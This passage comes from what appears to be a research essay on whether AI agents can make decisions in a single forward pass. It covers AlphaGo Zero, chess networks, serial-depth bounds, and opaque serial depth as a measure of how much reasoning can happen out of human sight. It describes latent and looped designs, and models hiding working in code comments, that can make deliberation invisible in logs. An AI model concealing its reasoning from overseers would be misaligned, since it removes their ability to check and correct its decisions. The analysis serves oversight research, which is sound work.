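In an agent, a charge for length can also teach the model to skip reasoning at whole turns, even at one like turn 195.

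### Search as the teacher

In expert iteration, the reasoning that the model internalises keeps improving, whereas in the methods above it stays much the same. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method using the board game Hex. A network (the apprentice) suggests moves immediately, and a search program (the expert) uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The apprentice then trains on the expert's choices, and its better suggestions improve the next round of search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the two parts complement each other, because search can find a strong move in one position but what it finds doesn't carry over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise.

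AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. As Google DeepMind (2017) explained when announcing it, the program began with random play and learned Go entirely from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop in detail:

1. The network looks at a position *s* and outputs (**p**, *v*), where **p** gives a probability to each move and *v* estimates who will win.
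2. The search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each follows moves that the network rates highly or that have gone well so far, and the network evaluates the new position it reaches.
3. The program turns the number of visits *N* to each move into new probabilities **π**, with πₐ proportional to *N*(*s*, *a*)^(1/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the most visited move. It then picks its move from them.
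4. When the game ends, *z* records who won. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term in step 4 pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls its first guess towards the search's output, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the capture, so it runs only 200 simulations on the capture, 1,200 on the quiet move and 200 on everything else. With τ = 1, the network's new target for the quiet move is 75%. After training, the network is likely to suggest the quiet move immediately in similar positions, and the search can use its simulations to look for problems with that move.

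After 40 days of this, the full-sized network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

The later network's rating without search gives the objection some support. The original AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the later network would win about 37% of its games against that program without searching, so it had learned to do in a single pass most of what the older program needed search to do. But adding search to the later network raised its rating by 2,130 points. If developers had dropped search once the network matched the old program, they would have had a player about as strong as the one from 2015.

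The network learned some things more slowly than others. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long runs of forced moves that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Perhaps a ladder is much easier to work out one move at a time than to judge at a glance.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to match the search of a chess engine, Stockfish 16, without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and played by scoring every legal move and choosing the best.

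The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people online, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. In this respect it did better than the people in Logan's alphabet experiment, though its new positions still came from the same game. It didn't match its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds a move, was rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

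Later networks have narrowed the gap between play with and without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a network that makes one pass per move, and 2466 when it makes one pass for each legal move. The paper ties its ratings to the earlier scale, on which AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, rated 2470 with 400 simulations a move. So a network without search now plays about as well as AlphaZero did with those 400 simulations. The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, also using one pass per move, won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Five games against one player are weak evidence for the title's "grandmaster-level", and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) instead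 uses "master" for play without search.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how people train these networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's network learns to predict how often a search visited each move. That target suits a network whose suggestions a search will check better than one that has to play its first choice. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes puzzles in which a Leela network finds the winning move in its middle layers but replaces it with a safer move in the last layer. In a smaller network, an intervention against this bias recovered most of the suppressed wins. Training a network to play without search might therefore improve its first choices without making it larger.

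The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also had trouble finishing games. In a completely winning position, it sometimes alternated between different ways of winning without making progress, and it could end up drawing or losing. Its input didn't include its past moves, and its training had scored a win in three moves the same as a win in five. The researchers had to use Stockfish to settle on a line. Rereading a plan should help a language-model agent avoid this problem, but someone or something has to make the plan first.

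The next comparison is between the same network with and without search. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network in two and a half days and tested it at five levels of search. Rating scales differ between sources, so only ratings from the same source are comparable.

| Program | No search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (Silver and colleagues) | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds) | 2,130 |
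| AlphaZero, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela, chess (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| Small network, chess (Braun) | 1,658 | 3,251 (100,000 searches) | 1,593 |

The first 100 searches gave Braun's network about 800 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. So a little deliberation produced most of the gain, at least in chess.

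The evidence is mixed on whether search adds less as a network's intuition improves. Leela's network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's without search, but gained 127 fewer points from the same number of simulations. *Chessformer*'s single-pass rating was 278 points higher than that of the network it replaced, but the full engine with search improved by somewhat over 100 points. Both comparisons suggest that search makes up for part of what a weaker network lacks. Braun found the opposite when comparing a network with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The original led by 176 points when both used 25 searches a move and by 258 when both used 250, so the stronger network gained more from the extra search. Search still improves all of these programs.

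### What training can buy

Since both training and search use computing power, a developer can spend more on one and less on the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots of them along the way, and tested some on the largest board with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. (A node is one position that the search examines.) To reach the same strength, a network with ten times the training needed about one fifteenth of the search. If *C* is the computing used in training and *T* the computing used per move, equal strength requires roughly

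*T* ∝ *C*^(−1.18)

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A player that needs 450 nodes could manage with 30 after ten times the training, and with 2 after a hundred times. The trade stops at one node, where there is no search left to remove.

The even exchange between thinking and training surprised Jones, who had expected thinking to take far less compute. Thinking has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

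That explanation also suggests when developers will find it worth training a model to answer without written reasoning. If extra training costs $9 million and saves nine cents of thinking per decision, it pays for itself after 100 million decisions. An agent that many companies use will copy far more batches of records than that. But it may never again meet 4,000 customer records with the same problem, in which case reasoning through the problem when it arises is cheaper than training for it. Training may still be worthwhile for rare decisions if one round improves many kinds of them at once, as general training often does.

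This trade-off between training and search assumes a fixed playing strength, though. A developer who trains a better network can also keep the search and get a stronger player, as the teams behind AlphaGo Zero and Leela did. Jones's best players had little room to improve because they were already about as good as perfect play on small Hex boards. In tasks with no such limit in sight, deliberation may always add something. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but the figure of fifteen comes from Hex alone, and Jones warns that the smooth curves may be partly due to the game's simple rules.

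### Where games mislead

A board-game program has the exact rules, so its search can compute the position that would follow each move it considers. A language model has to predict the consequences of its actions, using the same network whose first guess the reasoning is meant to improve. If the model wrongly treats the old customer table as unused, longer reasoning may only make it more confident. Training on that reasoning would then build the mistake into its immediate answers.

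Games are also cheap to simulate. Braun's training run used an estimated 100 billion simulations and cost $43 in computer rental. Developers can rehearse the technical parts of a database migration on copies of the database, but they can't easily simulate how customers will react. Intuition for that part will therefore take longer to train, if it can be trained at all.

The loop can go wrong even in games, which end with a clear result, if the recorded results become unreliable. To save computation, an earlier version of Braun's program searched long endgames only briefly and left them out of much of its training. It became bad at finishing won games, so more games reached the length limit, where the program had to guess the winner. At the worst point, over a third of the new training positions were labeled with these guesses, which made the network even worse. A language model that trains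 on its own majority answers runs a similar risk, because several attempts can agree on the same mistake.

Deliberation in these games is also unusual because the search program counts visits to positions instead of reasoning in words, and its goal never changes. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) identified no language model that played competition-level chess by reasoning in language. AlphaGo Zero's search can reveal that a capture is a bad way to win, but not that winning is the wrong aim. An agent deciding at turn 140 whether to switch off the privacy controls may have to judge whether finishing the job is worth it, and self-play in Go doesn't train a network to make that judgment in a single pass.

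## How much thinking fits in a single pass

Training can build a great deal of skill into a single pass, but it can't make the pass longer. If a decision needs more sequential steps than the pass allows, a model can make it in one pass only if training has taught it a method with fewer steps or stored the answer in advance.

### Layers, written tokens and circuits

A transformer keeps a separate column of numbers for each token in its context, and each layer updates all the columns at once. A column can use what earlier columns contained one layer below, so a result moves up a layer whenever another column uses it, and it never moves back down within a pass. A longer context gives the network more columns to update in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

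Suppose the notes for the database job list 100 tables in scrambled order, and each entry names the table it depends on. Following this chain one entry at a time takes 100 look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each look-up takes one layer, a 60-layer network can follow the chain through 60 tables in a single pass before it has to answer. If it can write down the name it has reached, the next pass can start from that name at the first layer. By writing one name per pass, it could follow a chain of any length that fits in its context.

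Computer scientists study limits like this with circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, and passes the result of each gate on to others. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in a row, so the depth is seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the four results in pairs, then adding the last two also takes seven additions, but in only three rounds, so the depth is three. Depth is roughly how long a calculation takes if any number of gates can work at the same time.

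*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as its input grows. If it answers directly and stores its numbers to a fixed precision, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Earlier work that allowed more precision found a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits can also take majority votes. If the model writes *T* steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, because it can write the value of one gate at a time and look up the earlier values in its own text. A few steps don't help much in theory, because the fixed-precision transformer stays within AC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

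Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which circuits can do in parallel. For the simplest version, a single layer was enough without written steps. The other three were tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a circuit. Complexity theorists conjecture, but have not proved, that no fixed depth is enough for these three. On these tasks, the transformers needed many layers or failed without written steps, but needed only a few layers with them.

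### Counting the steps in a real model

These theorems don't give a figure for any actual model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to calculate one. They define the depth of a network *f* as

Depth(*f*) = min over *C* of [ max over *P* in *C* of length(*P*) ]

where *C* is any circuit that computes the same function as the network, and *P* is any path through that circuit from an input to an output. In other words, one takes the shallowest circuit that does the job and counts the gates on its longest path. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network, because otherwise a circuit could look up every answer in an enormous table.

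A language model's opaque serial depth is the largest number of sequential steps its computation can take between points that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass. A chain of thought can make the whole computation far deeper without increasing the opaque serial depth, because each written token adds another point that people can interpret.

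Their smallest worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and turns any negative result into zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and turns negatives into zero (1), which makes 4.
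- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Neurons in the same layer work at the same time, so a wider layer adds steps only by making the sums longer.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. So 27 times the parameters brings only about 2.6 times the depth. In general, the depth of a pass is

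*O*(*L*(log *T* + log *D*))

Here *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens in the context, and *D* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token at each layer. The *O* means that depth grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant multiple. Each layer adds up long lists of products and combines information from up to *T* tokens, and the logarithms come from doing these additions in pairs. The layers run one after another, so the depth of a single layer is multiplied by *L*.

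Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly doubles the depth, but doubling the context of the smallest Gemma 3 model adds only eight steps. By turn 190 of the database job, an agent may have a hundred times as much text in its context as at turn 2, yet each pass through a model like this one would have only about 50 more steps to process it.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) revise the measure, mainly by specifying which points count as interpretable, a question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave largely to judgement. They count an output as interpretable if its tokens got their meaning from pre-training on human material, if nobody has since added other kinds of output, and if the model still treats the tokens as the same kind of data. The output still counts if later training garbles the reasoning. This makes the measure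 less informative about legibility, but a developer can calculate it before training begins.

They also let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and limit a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules the smallest Gemma 3 model needs at most 1,954 steps, less than half the earlier figure, although nothing about the model has changed. For a typical transformer, the revised depth is approximately

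*L*(4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The small Gemma model has 26 layers, a *D* of 1,152 and a maximum context of 32,768 tokens, for which the formula gives 1,976.

No openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many parameters. If developers keep increasing training compute as they have, depth will double every three or four years. Unless the basic design changes, most further growth in single-pass competence will therefore have to come from doing more at each step or using the steps better.

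### Planning in one pass

Planning seems naturally serial, since what an agent can do at step 10 depends on what it did in steps 1 to 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and may bring a reward. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in a reasonable time. But if some widely held conjectures are true, no circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem can do so in every case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

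Suppose the database agent has to spread its tables over several servers, putting each table on the first server with enough room. Where the 80th table goes depends on how much room the first 79 left on each server, and the only obvious way to find that out is to place them in order. An agent that had to give the whole layout immediately would have to work through all these placements inside its layers.

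An agent can often avoid the problem without writing any reasoning. It can place one table, read how much space remains, and place the next. The servers keep track of the running total, so each turn needs only a short calculation. Actions and observations can handle much of the serial work in a long task this way. The method works poorly when early mistakes are hard to undo, because the agent then needs to look ahead before it acts.

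Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models can look in one pass. They used maps in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre, and asked for the first stop on the way to a given endpoint. The first stops offer no clue to the answer, so a model has to trace the path. GPT-5.4, which they could prompt with examples but not train, handled paths of seven steps. They trained the other models on paths of a single length, with feedback only on the final answer. A tiny transformer learned to handle three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to handle five. The test was generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing on any of several map sizes. When models could write out the tracing, they solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates.

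The training may have limited these models more than the length of the pass did, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that planning requires writing. Adding layers to the tiny transformer didn't help. Large models that trained directly on paths of six to eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some that trained on shorter paths could then handle paths of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short paths with long ones. When Xu and colleagues gradually removed the written steps, their tiny transformer went from three steps to six on the simplest maps.

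So a single pass can hold more planning than models usually learn to do by themselves. This supports the objection, because agents tend to train on tasks of many lengths, which might teach them to plan further ahead, much as the mixed paths did. Still, even a 15-step plan is short compared with a 200-turn job.

### Ways around the limit

Most of the steps in a bound of 11,662 are single additions within long sums, and some do nothing that resembles thinking, so the bound doesn't mean that a model can reason through 11,662 steps in one pass. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two small repeated calculations in each of 61 layers contribute about 12,200 steps, although each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

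Bounds on the length of plans can be just as loose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that a 32-layer transformer could plan at most 89 steps ahead in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, with four blocks. The observed maximum was between 1.4 and 1.8 steps. A bound that is 50 times too high can rule out a plan of several thousand steps, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a model can plan ten steps ahead.

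The complexity theorems have a different weakness. They concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, but real jobs have a definite size. In the example of the five shuffled objects, two shuffles in a row are equivalent to some single shuffle, so one can combine 1,000 shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A million shuffles take 20 rounds. Even if no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, 60 layers might cover any length that comes up in real jobs.

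The chain of 100 tables has a similar shortcut. The first round works out where two look-ups lead from every table. The next round combines those results to find where four look-ups lead, then the next finds eight, so seven rounds are enough for the whole chain. The same method can find a route to a goal when the outcome of every action is certain, so a long plan doesn't always need a deep computation. But training may not produce this method, and the results on path-finding suggest that it often doesn't.

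A network can also skip the steps by memorizing the answer. Both definitions of depth rule out a table of every possible input because it would be impossibly large, but an agent needs to memorize only the cases that keep coming up. After training on thousands of migrations, it may correctly move customer tables before invoices without working out the order. Memorization helps less with long chains of steps that differ every time.

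More importantly for the objection, some of the most consequential decisions may need little depth. Before deleting the old database at turn 195, the agent should consider whether the new copy has passed its checks, whether a backup exists, and whether the owner has agreed. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so a network could consider them in parallel and combine the results. The model that Yu and colleagues trained to judge chatbot replies in four tokens may have handled its criteria in a similar way. The decision at turn 60 could need a longer chain of reasoning, because the agent might have to work out what moving 4,000 records into a notes column would do to the monthly bills, and then how customers would respond to the wrong bills.

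Because a single pass has limited serial depth, an agent needs written reasoning for long derivations, whether the stakes are high or low. It might be unable to plan the layout of its servers in a single pass but easily decide in one to switch off the privacy controls. An argument for deliberation in long tasks that relies only on serial depth therefore doesn't apply to the short decisions in which values matter most.

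### Designs that think without words

All of this assumes that a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones only as text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give formulas for several designs without this restriction, and Sheffield and colleagues add the looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token.

| Design | What carries results forward | Opaque serial depth |
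|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | *O*(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, updated at each token | *O*((*L* + *T*) log *D*) |
| Looped transformer | Activations from the previous loop | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Latent chain of thought | Hidden states from the previous pass | *O*(*L* *K*(log *T* + log *D*)) |

In the last row, *K* is the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing, so 1,000 steps make the depth about 1,000 times that of a single pass. If an agent could also store its hidden states and read them back later, the depth would have no fixed limit. Some designs, though, are less serial than they look. Mamba, for example, passes a hidden state from token to token, but the same result can be computed in parallel with only moderately more depth than a transformer's.

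*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, and that the company's researchers replied that they had limited its extent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this could still be two or three times the depth of the OpenAI models just before Astra. An increase that large would match several years of growth at the usual rate.

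Latent reasoning goes further and replaces the written chain of thought with a series of internal states. *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds eight extra positions after the prompt of a 36-layer model. In each cycle, the network processes these positions from layer 13 to layer 28, converts the result into weights over the words in its vocabulary, and feeds those weights back in at layer 12. The weights can favour several words at once and never have to form a sentence. The cycles stop when the weights settle, or after eight cycles at most. With eight cycles, the model runs about 160 layers in sequence before the first word of the answer, compared with 36 in an ordinary pass.

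Across eight maths, science and coding tests, the model averaged 45.8% with an ordinary written chain of thought, 47.9% with J-CoT and 50.2% when the researchers also trained the parts that pass the weights along. The written methods could use only a similar amount of sequential computation, so the comparison doesn't show that latent reasoning beats long written reasoning.

The effect of extra cycles is more relevant to the objection. Increasing the maximum number of cycles from 4 to 16 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 27.4% to 38.5%, and a 405-billion-parameter model's from 45.0% to 63.4%. The larger model, which started with a higher score, also gained more from thinking longer. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained a model to look several tokens ahead internally before choosing the next one, which raised its accuracy on standard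 9×9 Sudoku from 15% to 35%.

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly, so a later word can influence an earlier one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies DiffusionGemma, a Google model of this kind. Each revision passes on a draft in ordinary tokens, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the model's guesses about which word belongs there. If people can't interpret these blends, the maximum of 48 revisions forms one unbroken stretch of up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, though, which cuts the depth to about a third.

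Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce each blend to its few most likely words without lowering the model's test scores, and that these words were mostly guesses at nearby parts of the final text. If the blends count as interpretable on this evidence, the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Sheffield and colleagues don't count the blends as interpretable, because pre-training didn't give them a clear meaning in human language, so they class the model as deep.

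The model does the same computation whichever figure one prefers. Opaque serial depth is useful for estimating how much reasoning could happen out of sight. To judge whether an agent had the chance to deliberate, it makes more sense to count all the steps before it acts, whether or not anyone can read the intermediate stages.

Unlike a standard transformer, these newer designs let an agent think at length before acting without writing any reasoning. At turn 60, an agent could spend 16 internal cycles comparing the three options for the stray records and then write only a command. Its transcript would look the same as if it had acted without deliberating. The extra cycles wouldn't prove that it had weighed the options, since it might have used them to count records, and Engels and colleagues saw little sign of reasoning between DiffusionGemma's revisions when they first looked. The evidence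 would be stronger if the agent used more cycles on hard choices than on routine ones, and chose differently when someone cut the cycles short. A fall in written reasoning therefore supports the objection only if it means that one pass has become enough for the decision, and it could instead mean that the agent now deliberates in some other form.

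## How fast performance without reasoning is improving

If the objection's first premise is right, successive models should keep improving with written reasoning turned off. Their apparent improvement depends a great deal on how strictly researchers turn it off.

### Two trends on one index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can link old tests to new ones through models evaluated on both, which allows comparisons across years. A single test wouldn't work because one that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is too easy to show differences between the models of 2026.

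Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the calculation for a similar index that uses only maths tests. It assumes that the chance of model *i* answering question *j* correctly is

*P* = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

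Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models and about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

These two rates describe different periods. The non-reasoning trend uses ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning trend uses thirteen, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the two overlap by less than six months. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning trend ends there. The slower rate can't show whether improvement without reasoning sped up or slowed down afterwards.

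Progress may well have sped up. Epoch's report found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast. But in the same few months, developers let models use more computing power when answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which could also improve the answers models give without reasoning. If it does, some of the 14 points a year come from that improvement.

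The report also warns that the faster progress may not be general. It appeared on measures that focus heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the reasoning models. A computer can't check whether an agent was right to drop 4,000 customer records, so that kind of judgement may have improved more slowly.

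Models that answer without long reasoning seem to have kept improving at something like the old rate after February 2025, but the evidence is weak. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer hadn't trained it to write chains of thought, scored 140.6 in July 2025. Extending the old non-reasoning trend line to that month gives 137.9. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version of GPT-5.5, scored 143.6 in May 2026, when the extended line reaches 143.1. Each score is uncertain by a few points either way, and GPT-5.5 Instant may do some reasoning.

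### One model, with and without reasoning

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids the problem of different periods. In July 2025, Alibaba released one version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering and an "Instruct" version that is supposed to answer directly. The reasoning version scores 144.8 on Epoch's index and the Instruct version 139.0. The best reasoning models gain those 5.8 points in about five months, while the best non-reasoning models used to take about eleven months.

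Epoch's data contain several other pairs, although some of the versions came out months apart and may differ in other ways:

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |
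| Kimi K2, July 2025: 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 146.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026: 143.6 | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 158.7 | 15.1 |

The gaps for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are similar, so during 2025 the models without long reasoning improved about as fast as those with it, staying about six points behind. The gap for GPT-5.5 is far wider. This could mean that reasoning models are now improving faster, but the Instant model may be a smaller network, in which case much of the gap isn't due to reasoning.

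Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lets users switch reasoning off. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent tests, reports in *Opus 4.6* (2026) that the model did best in most of the firm's ten tests with reasoning at maximum effort. With reasoning off, it scored 46 on the firm's overall index, compared with a median of 22 for non-reasoning models at similar prices, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026).

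The exception was TerminalBench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands. Opus 4.6 got its best score there with reasoning off. This test is more like the database job than most of the others, so the result gives the objection some support, though it comes from one model on one test. An agent in a terminal can try a command, read the error and try another, which may replace some of the thinking it would otherwise do in advance.

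Arena's *Studying the Frontier* used data from December 2025 to compare models' ratings on ordinary prompts with their ratings on the hardest prompts from expert users. The ratings come from people who compare models' answers. The median reasoning model gained 15 points on the expert prompts, and the median non-reasoning model lost 9. But another Claude model, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 85 points with reasoning off, the most of any model, and only 52 with it on. The gain also depends on the rating for ordinary prompts, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that reasoning made its answers worse. The medians also somewhat understate how well models can answer without reasoning, since many of the non-reasoning models were old.

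### Reasoning that moves somewhere else

A model with its reasoning switched off can still reason in its answer. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, tested several recent Instruct models on AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students. Many of them wrote out thousands of tokens of working, including hesitations and false starts. A small Qwen3 Instruct model from July 2025 scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the earlier version had with reasoning off, and it seems to have done so largely by writing much more. The Instruct version of Qwen3-235B came out in the same month. If it also reasons at length in its answers, the gap of 5.7 points understates how much it depends on that reasoning.

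A model can also reason in code comments when its reasoning mode is off. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, with reasoning off as with it on. The model had access to Python, and it repeatedly wrote programs that contained long comments and printed something simple. The programs did almost nothing, but the comments served as a chain of thought. An agent moving a database could do the same in its migration scripts, so a log with no reasoning tokens wouldn't prove that the agent had acted without deliberating.

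Models told to answer immediately sometimes write out their reasoning anyway. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told models to give only the answer to arithmetic problems. In one set-up, in which the models first had to count, Claude Opus 4.5 still wrote out its reasoning in about 60% of its outputs and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 90%. Discarding those outputs can overstate accuracy without reasoning, because the remaining ones tend to be for easier questions. Opus 4.5 got 67% of the remaining problems right. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer for it, so that it could only fill in the number, it almost never reasoned and its accuracy was 57%.

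The models in Epoch's slower trend, which rises 6 points a year, weren't trained to reason at length, but they could still work through a problem in their answers. The trend therefore doesn't measure single-pass competence, which may have grown faster or more slowly. To measure it, researchers need tests in which models must give the answer before any working.

### Chains of facts

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran tests of this strict kind. In each question, the model has to use one fact to find the next. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, for example, it has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Any words before "radon" make the answer wrong. Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts and questions with many possible answers, so that memorising the whole question or guessing would rarely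 work. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97% of the questions right when it could reason in writing.

| Model | Released | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

On questions with four steps, every model scored at or near chance. The table shows a large improvement in under three years, though Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which came out six months earlier.

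If Gemini 3 Pro made each link between two facts correctly 60% of the time, it would get 36% of three-step questions right, which is close to its actual score, and about 22% of four-step questions. But its actual score on four-step questions is near chance. Compounding errors can't easily explain such a sudden drop, but a limit on how many steps fit in one pass could.

Much of the difficulty seems to be recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Agents often work in conditions closer to these, since the plan, the table names and the error messages are all in their context.

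Combining facts is also easier when a model can recall them at the same time. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. As a test, he asked whether any model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. In a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 got 86% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. But when they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, which takes one more step, their scores fell to 7% and 36%.

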